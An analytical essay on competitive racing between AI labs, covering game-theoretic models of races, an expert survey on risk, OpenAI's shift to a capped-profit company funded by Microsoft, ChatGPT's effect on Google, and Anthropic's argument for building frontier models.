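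Labs write pitches to impress funders, so a rival who believes one is more likely to overestimate the lab than underestimate it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that overestimating a rival can lead a lab to invest too much in capabilities. They cite Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Secrecy doesn't solve this problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. The longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before the other responds, and the harder it is for the two to sustain mutual restraint. Ignorance is safest in the Armstrong model partly because no one in that model can choose to wait.

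### When a race does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when racing makes regulation worthwhile. In their model, teams that skip precautions work s times as fast as careful ones (s here is speed), but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Teams copy whichever behaviour pays better. When the final prize is close and very large, careful development is better for the teams as a group if

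p > 1 − 1/s

but copying leads them to adopt it only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the teams race even though they would all do better with precautions, and Han and colleagues think regulation is worthwhile. Above 78%, the teams take precautions without regulation. Below 33%, regulation reduces the total benefit by slowing the teams down. That total includes only the teams' own benefits, so a bystander who gets no share of the prize but would suffer in a disaster could reasonably want regulation at a much lower risk than 33%.

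Safety research can encourage racing. Robert Trager and several co-authors studied a trade-off between safety and performance, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains for general readers. A breakthrough that makes AI systems safer also lets a company push their performance further at the same risk as before, a little like a driver who goes faster because of a seatbelt. Competing companies can use up the whole safety gain this way, unless they are already pushing performance as far as they practically can.

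Gan finds a smaller effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66%. Publishing an alignment method that takes few resources may therefore speed up a lab's rivals and still leave the world safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition can instead increase investment in safety. It considers competing firms that depend on the same AI provider. These firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because they compete on safety too. This effect is more plausible for everyday failures that customers notice than for rare disasters.

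### How progress reaches rivals

Labs learn from each other most directly through published methods. In 2017, Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Within a year, OpenAI, which later became a competitor to Google, used that design as the basis for its first GPT model.

Publication also reduces the reward for racing to the next idea, since everyone will soon have it. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and selectively, so their rivals get useful methods but still have an incentive to race.

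A demonstration can help rivals even if the method stays secret, because they learn from it which expensive experiments are worth running. The best-known example is Google's response to the release of ChatGPT. In a later example, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. OpenAI showed that the model did better with more time to think, but gave few details about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, reported results similar to o1's in mathematics and coding, and published its method.

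*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that such announcements push competitors to release quickly, often by cutting short their planned safety evaluations. Outsiders can easily see when a release happened, but they seldom learn which tests the company dropped to release sooner.

Staff who leave a lab take with them knowledge that never appears in papers. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is the clearest example. Established companies also buy this knowledge by hiring. Felstead cites a July 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta recruited Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million.

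One lab's success also attracts investment to its competitors. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. Its three founders had recently left Google DeepMind and Meta and had not yet released a model, so investors were funding the chance that Mistral would become another OpenAI.

The effect of price competition is less clear. DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, and larger Chinese companies cut their own prices within weeks. Alibaba cut some by as much as 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free. Low prices can make a lab hurry to offer something better that it can charge more for. They also reduce profits, which leaves less money for research, including safety research. A lab with rich investors can carry on despite lower profits, but it then depends more on those investors.

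### What 272 experts expected

Experts rank racing among the most severe risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

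The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

"Competitive dynamics" meant developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating if nothing changed was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical precautions, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study.

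A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than the extinction that some founders of safety labs fear. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

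Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to judge how much harm a race could do, but not whether one lab's fundraising or releases make another lab hurry. Many people who accept that racing is dangerous doubt that any single lab makes much difference to it.

### Whether rivals would have moved anyway

The main objection is that rivals would have made the same progress anyway. Google had the transformer, the money and the chips before OpenAI had a product, and many companies could see that larger models worked better. On this view, if one safety lab had stayed out of the race, other companies would have led it on the same schedule. DeepSeek's history gives the objection some support. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI first showed o1, DeepSeek published the learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's demonstration may have encouraged DeepSeek, but the work had already started.

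The objection could be right at one time and wrong at another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm keeps developing, regardless of what its rival does, as long as the danger looks small compared with the profits. Once the danger looks large enough, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. If both men meant it, their companies' speed now depends partly on what rivals do. That was easy to say, though, since neither expected anyone to take up the offer.

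Gan's model has a similar condition, which depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each lab keeps no matter who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. By the same reasoning, if one lab sped up, its rivals would follow only if the prize was large. A lab that convinces the industry that the prize is enormous may therefore make the objection less true.

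Even a strong response from rivals may not bring powerful AI forward by much. In Gan's baseline, halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the dangerous period only from 18 months to about 22, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage. But those four months could matter a great deal to safety researchers if the extra time came near the end of the period.

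Dated records from inside the companies would be the best evidence of whether one lab's announcements speed up its rivals. If a rival had ordered its chips and scheduled its training run before an announcement, the announcement did not cause those decisions. It probably did cause a spending increase that the rival's board approved a week later and attributed to the announcement. Researchers could also compare announcements that surprised the industry with ones that everybody expected, since rivals who would have moved anyway should not change their budgets after a surprise. They could also check whether competitors slow down or keep to their dates when a technical fault delays one lab's model by, say, three months. Companies keep most of these records private, so people on both sides argue mainly from public release dates, which usually fit either view.

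## How OpenAI's need for capital changed it, 2015 to 2022

A lawsuit has exposed many OpenAI records that help explain why the company sped up, the kind of records few AI companies publish. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused two others, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of abandoning the lab's charitable mission and profiting from the change. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge agreed, so the court never decided whether he was right (Michigan Public, 2026). The court also dismissed his claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor (Fortune, 2026). Both sides had released emails and notes that helped their own case. Brockman's private notes are especially useful because he wasn't writing for an audience.

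### A pledge of $1 billion

At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion, and the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published his email and reported receiving less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, in total roughly a seventh of the $1 billion pledged. In July 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) still described OpenAI as having been endowed with $1 billion.

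At a meeting in November 2017, Musk complained that people named on the website had contributed nothing and that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk had already suspended his quarterly donations by then. OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to the trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

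### Why the founders decided they needed billions

In February 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that large computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than powerful ideas. Sixteen months later, he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI published both emails in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Between the two emails, researchers had learned to make hundreds of chips work together on one experiment. Google's extra chips had let it run more experiments than a university could, and now they also let it run much bigger ones.

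In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI would need. It had 600 specialised chips and wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google's main AI team had about 100,000. OpenAI's spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought it could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". This ambition can't have come from investors, because OpenAI had none at the time.

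The founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused, telling him they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They considered the question of control vital, but the prospect of personal wealth had affected their judgment on it before the company existed. They admitted in the same email that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" influence them, and had not challenged Musk about control because they thought their own equity was good enough.

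They spent the winter looking for money. One plan was to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public, but they and Musk turned against it. In January 2018, Brockman reported that the wealthy people he had met were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite for investments". Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google unless it grew enormously or joined Tesla. He left the board in February, and in December wrote to his former colleagues, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

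OpenAI was not about to run out of money when he wrote that. Altman testified in 2026 that it had been operating on very little money after Musk's donations stopped, but in December 2018 he told Musk it had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Brockman had estimated in November 2017 that OpenAI could use at most $150 million the following year, and that more money wouldn't speed up its work at that point. The founders wanted billions for the models they expected to build later.

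OpenAI published its Charter during this search; Clark described it to Congress as recent in April 2018. In it, OpenAI expressed fear of a race and promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first. But it also committed itself to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", arguing that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and said it expected to need substantial resources. A lab that must stay at the cutting edge has to keep up with its fastest rival, so it can't choose its own speed.

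### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019, the founders created OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. They called it a capped-profit company, because investors' returns above a fixed multiple would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times what they put in. An investor who paid $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion:

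| Payout without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Below the cap, investors gained from OpenAI's growth as they would in an ordinary start-up. If OpenAI was worth $1 billion when an investor bought in, and it issued no further stakes, the cap would make no difference until the company was worth $100 billion. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) quotes a newspaper's verdict that such a high cap "might as well not exist" and treats the new company as a serious erosion of OpenAI's nonprofit status. According to Kahn, OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to humanity.

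That answer depends on OpenAI building AGI, and it concerns only who would get the money afterwards. The cap did not limit how much OpenAI could raise, how quickly it trained larger models or how much it sold. An investor whose returns were far below the cap had good reason to want all three to increase.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", and news outlets reported in 2023 that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so an investor willing to wait might never reach it.

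The limits on investors' power were stricter. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could own stakes in it at one time. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) noted that investors and employees also had to sign agreements putting OpenAI's principles ahead of profit. In an October 2022 message meant for Musk, Altman wrote that the board could "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

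If the board had used that power, OpenAI would have struggled to raise money again or keep its staff, whose pay included equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard article, argues that AI start-ups must watch everyone they pay in equity, not only ordinary stockholders, because they depend so heavily on scarce talent and large technology companies. The board crisis of 2023 would show how hard it was for the directors to use their strong legal power.

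OpenAI was slower to change how it described itself. In its tax filing for 2019, it still stated its goal as benefiting humanity, unconstrained by a need for financial return, according to Fortune (2026), which compared the wording of its filings year by year.

### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, about seven times as much as donors ever gave the nonprofit. In return, OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft would also become the preferred partner for turning OpenAI's technology into products (Microsoft, 2019). SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that the investment was in cash but that Altman expected to spend most of it on computing power, which would return much of the money to Microsoft as revenue.

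Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a significant minority of the company and had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used. OpenAI wouldn't disclose the cap on Microsoft's profits. Brockman saw no conflict with the lab's founding ideals, since OpenAI could choose which technologies to license and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. OpenAI could turn down any one licence, but refusing many would have been harder because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and would soon want more money.

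Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in a June 2019 email that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training AI models. The email later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. OpenAI had set out to provide a counterweight to Google, and it now had an investor that wanted one for commercial reasons. Microsoft invested about $2 billion more in 2021, without announcing it at the time.

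### From GPT-2 to a paid product

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it wrote that it was concentrating entirely on new technology, not commercial products. It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn investors a return. It began selling access to a model fifteen months after the announcement.

A month before that announcement, in February 2019, OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several fairly convincing paragraphs. It withheld the full model in case people used it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, a decision critics called a publicity stunt. It then released larger and larger versions over the following months. In August, two graduate students announced that they had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 of computing time, so anyone with a modest budget could have done the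 same. OpenAI released the full model in November.

Withholding GPT-2 was less of a break with the founding plan than the lab's name implies. The launch statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". A few weeks later, Musk received Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, which warned that sharing everything could help the most careless developer. Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk replied "Yup". From March 2019, however, secrecy also protected something OpenAI might sell, and outsiders could no longer easily tell whether it was withholding work for safety or for commercial reasons.

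Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people for *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. She concluded that competitiveness and the growing need for funding had worn away the founders' ideals of transparency and collaboration. Staff described a secret project to train one system on text, images and other data with a huge amount of computing power. OpenAI's leaders thought this was the most promising route to AGI. Many of her sources were anonymous, and unhappy people may have been more willing to talk, but her account fits what OpenAI did next.

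In June 2020, OpenAI offered customers paid access to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, through an interface that let them use the model without getting a copy of it. OpenAI said that sales would help pay for its research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. It could not have cut them off if they had downloaded the model. Both reasons were plausible, but in September OpenAI granted Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, and safety doesn't explain why only OpenAI's main investor should have that.

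At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied the common explanations that they left in protest against Microsoft or against selling products. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and said the disagreement was about how to develop AI and whether he could trust the organisation's leaders to do it well. By then he had an incentive to say so, since Anthropic had taken billions from Amazon and Google. The split added another company developing frontier AI. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, nearly as much as donors had given OpenAI's nonprofit in its whole history.

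### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. It had more than a million users within five days.

OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that the company had been preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, when some of its executives began to worry that rivals would upstage it with their own chatbots. In mid-November 2022 they told staff to release a chatbot quickly using an older model, and ChatGPT was ready thirteen days later. They also expected users' reactions to help them improve GPT-4. Roose's sources did not mention pressure from investors, and fear of rivals seems to have been enough to prompt the release.

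Google already had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, which it had shown in 2021 but not released to the public. In December 2022, its managers told staff that a company of Google's size had to be more careful about its reputation than a start-up. Later that month, the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

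This is stronger evidence that one lab sped up another than release dates alone would be. Google had the technology and had chosen to wait, then reassigned staff within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, whose success surprised even OpenAI. Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually. It already knew how to build one, as LaMDA shows, but the launch changed how long it thought it could wait.

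*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how such haste can weaken safety work without anyone deciding to abandon it. Review teams keep their titles and published principles but have less time to examine each product and less power to delay it. When staff must prepare a chatbot in thirteen days, reviewers have little opportunity to object.

### The case for gradual release

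OpenAI's main defence is that powerful AI is safer if it reaches the public in steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. People, companies and governments can learn to live with each model before a stronger one arrives, and developers can discover kinds of misuse they did not predict. If a lab kept its progress secret for ten years, everyone else would have to adjust all at once. In April 2026 OpenAI was still arguing that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", in a statement quoted by Index.vn (2026).

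Events have given this argument some support. Politicians paid far more attention to AI in the year after ChatGPT's release than in the preceding years, when researchers were publishing papers about language models. The British government held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, which it probably would not have done if ministers had not tried such a product themselves.

People need time to adapt between advances in AI, and a release that alarms rivals can shorten that time. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly would each make the race speed up less, according to the safety document OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI added that recent experience had shown how little a quiet launch could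 help when the public could easily use a new ability, which sounds like a reference to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer, and it released the model without waiting another six.

The argument is also more about how to release a model than when to build one. Altman tried to address timing in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He suggested that if developers build AGI early, there will be fewer spare chips to suddenly put to use, so progress afterwards should be slower and easier to manage. That works only if building AGI early doesn't also cause companies to make many more chips. OpenAI later weakened this case by joining a $500 billion plan for new data centres.

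### Ambition, scaling or investors

After March 2019, OpenAI went from a lab with no plans for a product to a company that sold access to its models and gave Microsoft, its largest investor, an exclusive licence. Critics who blame capital can point to these changes, and the licence is hard to explain without Microsoft's money. But OpenAI wanted to lead the field before Microsoft invested. In 2017, Sutskever wanted it to have the best results every year, and in 2018, when it relied on donations, its Charter committed it to being at the cutting edge.

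In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, Altman asked Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison was awkward for a lab that feared races, because the Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon before an enemy did. Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned "startup-like compensation if it works", according to emails collected by TechEmails in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. By June he was describing the mission as creating the first general AI. Musk shared this ambition, and in 2016 he urged his colleagues to work with a "high sense of urgency".

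Even so, the founders seem to have been sincere about safety and the nonprofit while also wanting to be first, and they never settled which mattered more. In January 2018, Brockman wrote privately to Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. Four months earlier, Altman had told the others that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

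A defender of OpenAI could answer that motives made little difference, because the cost of frontier research would have forced any lab to change. OpenAI's researchers calculated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Brockman told Hao that OpenAI needed enough capital to match or exceed that growth to stay relevant. Donors who gave $50 million a year could not have kept up for long. DeepMind, which began as an independent company with similar worries about AI, sold itself to Google in 2014.

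The trend reflected how much a few rich labs, including OpenAI, had chosen to spend, and it was not inevitable. The costs were also spread over time. Outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at between $5 million and $12 million. A lab with OpenAI's donations could have paid that once, but could not also have paid for the staff, the failed experiments and a much larger successor.

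Scaling was so expensive that OpenAI had to find investors to stay at the frontier, and its founders were too ambitious to seriously consider leaving it. In notes from November 2017, Brockman ranked the futures they could accept: a for-profit company with suitable controls, a nonprofit with a great deal of money, or quitting to start something of their own. He did not list a small nonprofit that studied other companies' models.

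## Anthropic's argument for building frontier models, and the objections

Anthropic's seven founders had seen OpenAI take investors' money and sell its models, and in 2021 they started a company that would do both. Their argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not a safety lab builds it.
2. Some of the most useful safety research needs frontier models.
3. Frontier models cost so much that the lab must raise commercial money.
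4. A careful lab that succeeds commercially can push its rivals to be more careful too, which Anthropic calls a race to the top.

Even if these premises are all true, the decision could still be a mistake, because another frontier company gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The good the company does has to outweigh that harm.

### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

The fullest early version of the argument is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In 2019, several of the founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as developers add compute and data. They had thought that difficulties with logical reasoning or handling images might stop progress, but by 2023 models had overcome some of these difficulties. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more.

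By 2022 many developers were already building large models. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said, "It seems like everyone has one nowadays," and mentioned models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and others in China, South Korea and Israel.

That is fairly good evidence that one small company could not have stopped AI progress by staying out. But the founders had led the work on GPT-3, so they had helped cause some of the progress they now called predictable. The premise also concerns whether powerful AI will arrive, but safety researchers care a great deal about when it arrives. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI to develop over centuries but had to prepare for what it expected. This treats the pace of AI partly as something outside the company's control, although a frontier company's own decisions affect it.

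Anthropic has since called its position a "calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", careful labs should be at the frontier. The Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted that passage to mock it, objecting to the company's military work and to powerful people keeping the technology for themselves.

### Why safety research might need frontier models

Anthropic expects some of the worst dangers to appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers can't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic thinks researchers will need large models to prove it.

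Amodei gave the interviewer an example of an ability appearing suddenly. A model with 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while a model with 100 billion got the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. Yet a general measure of how well models predict text had improved smoothly between the two sizes. If a dangerous ability appeared the same way, researchers with only the smaller model might have no warning.

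Researchers need access to a frontier model for this work, but they don't necessarily need to build one. Amodei said in the same interview that academics could do some safety research with limited access to large models, or none. A developer can also let outsiders study its models, though few offered much access in 2022. Anthropic also wanted to build its own models so that it could put new safety methods into working products quickly. A university can't do that, so this is a stronger argument for owning a frontier model than the research reasons are.

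### Paying for the models

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2022 that training large models had become "almost prohibitively expensive", and suggested that governments should pay for academic safety research. Anthropic planned to earn money from its own models later. A year later, its *Core Views* described the resulting conflict: safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier.

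Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found Anthropic's argument unpersuasive. In his reading notes, titled *Anthropic*, he objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or staff, all of whom would gain by going faster. He thought that if Anthropic claimed it would resist those incentives, it needed to explain how. He also wanted to know why other labs would take notice of its safety work.

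Anthropic's partial answer was a plan to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards, and to let outsiders check whether it had met them. It published the first version of these commitments six months later. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own, which makes Matuschak's objection look stronger now than it did in 2023.

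Amodei acknowledged the pressure from funders in a 2025 message to staff about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that investors who may fund future rounds gain "soft power", which makes their requests harder to refuse. He proposed accepting whatever money came without conditions and refusing if investors asked for any.

### How hard the safety problem has to be

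The case for Anthropic also depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. *Core Views* describes three possibilities. If the problem is easy, existing methods are nearly enough and what any one lab does matters less. If the problem is hard but solvable, a lab that finds better methods and spreads them could prevent a catastrophe. If nobody can solve it, Anthropic said its job would be to provide the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that others could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

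The argument for a frontier safety lab is strongest in the middle case. Mowshowitz (2026) makes much the same judgment in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he says that Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is well beyond them. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

The last case would put Anthropic in the awkward position of arguing against the product it sells. It wrote that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act as though it could be in that case until it had enough evidence otherwise. It did not say which results would convince it to stop.

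### Holding Claude back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic was releasing Claude by March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed. It also kept most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress.

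Anthropic probably lost a lot through this restraint. If it had released a chatbot in the summer of 2022, it might have won the attention and customers that went to OpenAI, and perhaps prompted Google's "code red" a few months earlier. Nobody can be sure, because the first Claude may have been less polished than ChatGPT. The episode also supports the founders' belief that somebody else would go ahead, since their restraint kept such a chatbot from the public for only about half a year.

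### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Several people believed that Anthropic had made a broader promise not to push the frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, thought this was an explicit policy. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, came away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 with the impression that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier, use them for safety research and release only its second-best. It would wait for another company to release something stronger before catching up. Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder led Anthropic's $580 million funding round that year, reportedly had the same understanding.

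Anthropic's leaders made weaker statements in public. In the 2022 interview, Amodei said, "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead", and opposed building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations or stirring up hype about them. He wanted Anthropic's models to be "reasonably close to state of the art". In *Core Views*, the company promised to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Neither amounts to a promise never to release the best model. Some employees later described the restraint as a strategic priority at the time, not a commitment.

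Moskovitz and Branwen may have heard a firmer commitment than Amodei meant to make, or he may have meant it and later changed his mind. Nobody has published a record of the conversations, so outsiders can't tell which. But careless listening is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two well-informed people, one of them an investor, came away believing nearly the same thing. If Anthropic did have such a policy, it never announced that it had dropped it.

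The 2023 pitch to investors seems to contradict the reported promise, unless Anthropic meant only to leave new companies behind. Branwen suggested that Anthropic could keep the promise and still leave new companies behind by holding an unreleased model in reserve. New companies would give up because they knew Anthropic could release the model if they became a threat. Others doubted that investors would pay billions for a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. The doubt is reasonable, although OpenAI raised billions while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

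Anthropic kept to the reported promise in its early releases but not in its later ones. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, although Claude 2 could take in longer documents. In March 2024, Anthropic said that Claude 3 Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. In April 2026, it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

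In 2022, Anthropic held back a model that it could have used to start a race. It similarly withheld Mythos in 2026, when it was ahead in the race. About two months later, in June, it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards. The Next Web discussed the release alongside the company's plan to sell shares and its weakened safety pledge.

### When another competitor lowers the risk

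A simple inequality shows what would have to be true for a new safety lab to make the world safer. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the new lab, the entrant, stays out. If it enters and a rival still leads, its entry has made everyone hurry and the risk rises to r + a. If the entrant leads, the risk is e. With q as the chance that it leads, the risk after entry is

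q·e + (1 − q)(r + a)

Entry lowers the risk only if this comes to less than r, which simplifies to

q(r + a − e) > a

The table shows how likely the entrant must be to lead if r is 20%.

| Risk added by haste (a) | Risk if the entrant leads (e) | Chance of leading (q) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 23% |
| 3% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 6% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 6% | 15% | 55% |
| 3% | 20% | 100%, which is impossible |

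Money buys compute, which raises the entrant's chance of leading (q), but pressure from funders may also make it less careful, which would raise e. Suppose a lab with modest funding has a 30% chance of leading and e is 10%. With a at 3%, the risk after entry is 19.1%, slightly lower than if the lab had stayed out. Suppose it then raises much more money, and its chance of leading rises to 35% while e rises to 15%. The risk becomes 20.2%, and the world would have been safer without the lab. At that level of e, its chance of leading would have to be about 49% to bring the risk back to 19.1%.

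Anthropic's reported promise not to push the frontier would have limited how much it sped up the race, because rivals have less reason to hurry if a lab never releases the best model. It would also have made it harder for Anthropic to lead. The company would have had to do most of its good by publishing research and setting an example.

Setting a good example could justify a lab's entry even if it never took the lead. If rivals copied enough of its precautions to lower the risk by 4 percentage points, while its entry raised the risk by 3, the world would be safer than if the lab had stayed out. Some defenders add that money invested in Anthropic would otherwise have gone to less careful start-ups or into Google's own models. Investors might also have kept that money out of AI altogether.

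Nobody knows the true values, but by 2026 Anthropic had led its American rivals at least for a time, so a 23% chance no longer seemed ambitious. Much of the disagreement is now about whether the world would be safer with Anthropic in the lead, and whether rivals have followed its example.

### Whether rivals followed its example

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By early 2025, Meta had published one and xAI had published a draft. This sequence is the best evidence for a race to the top.

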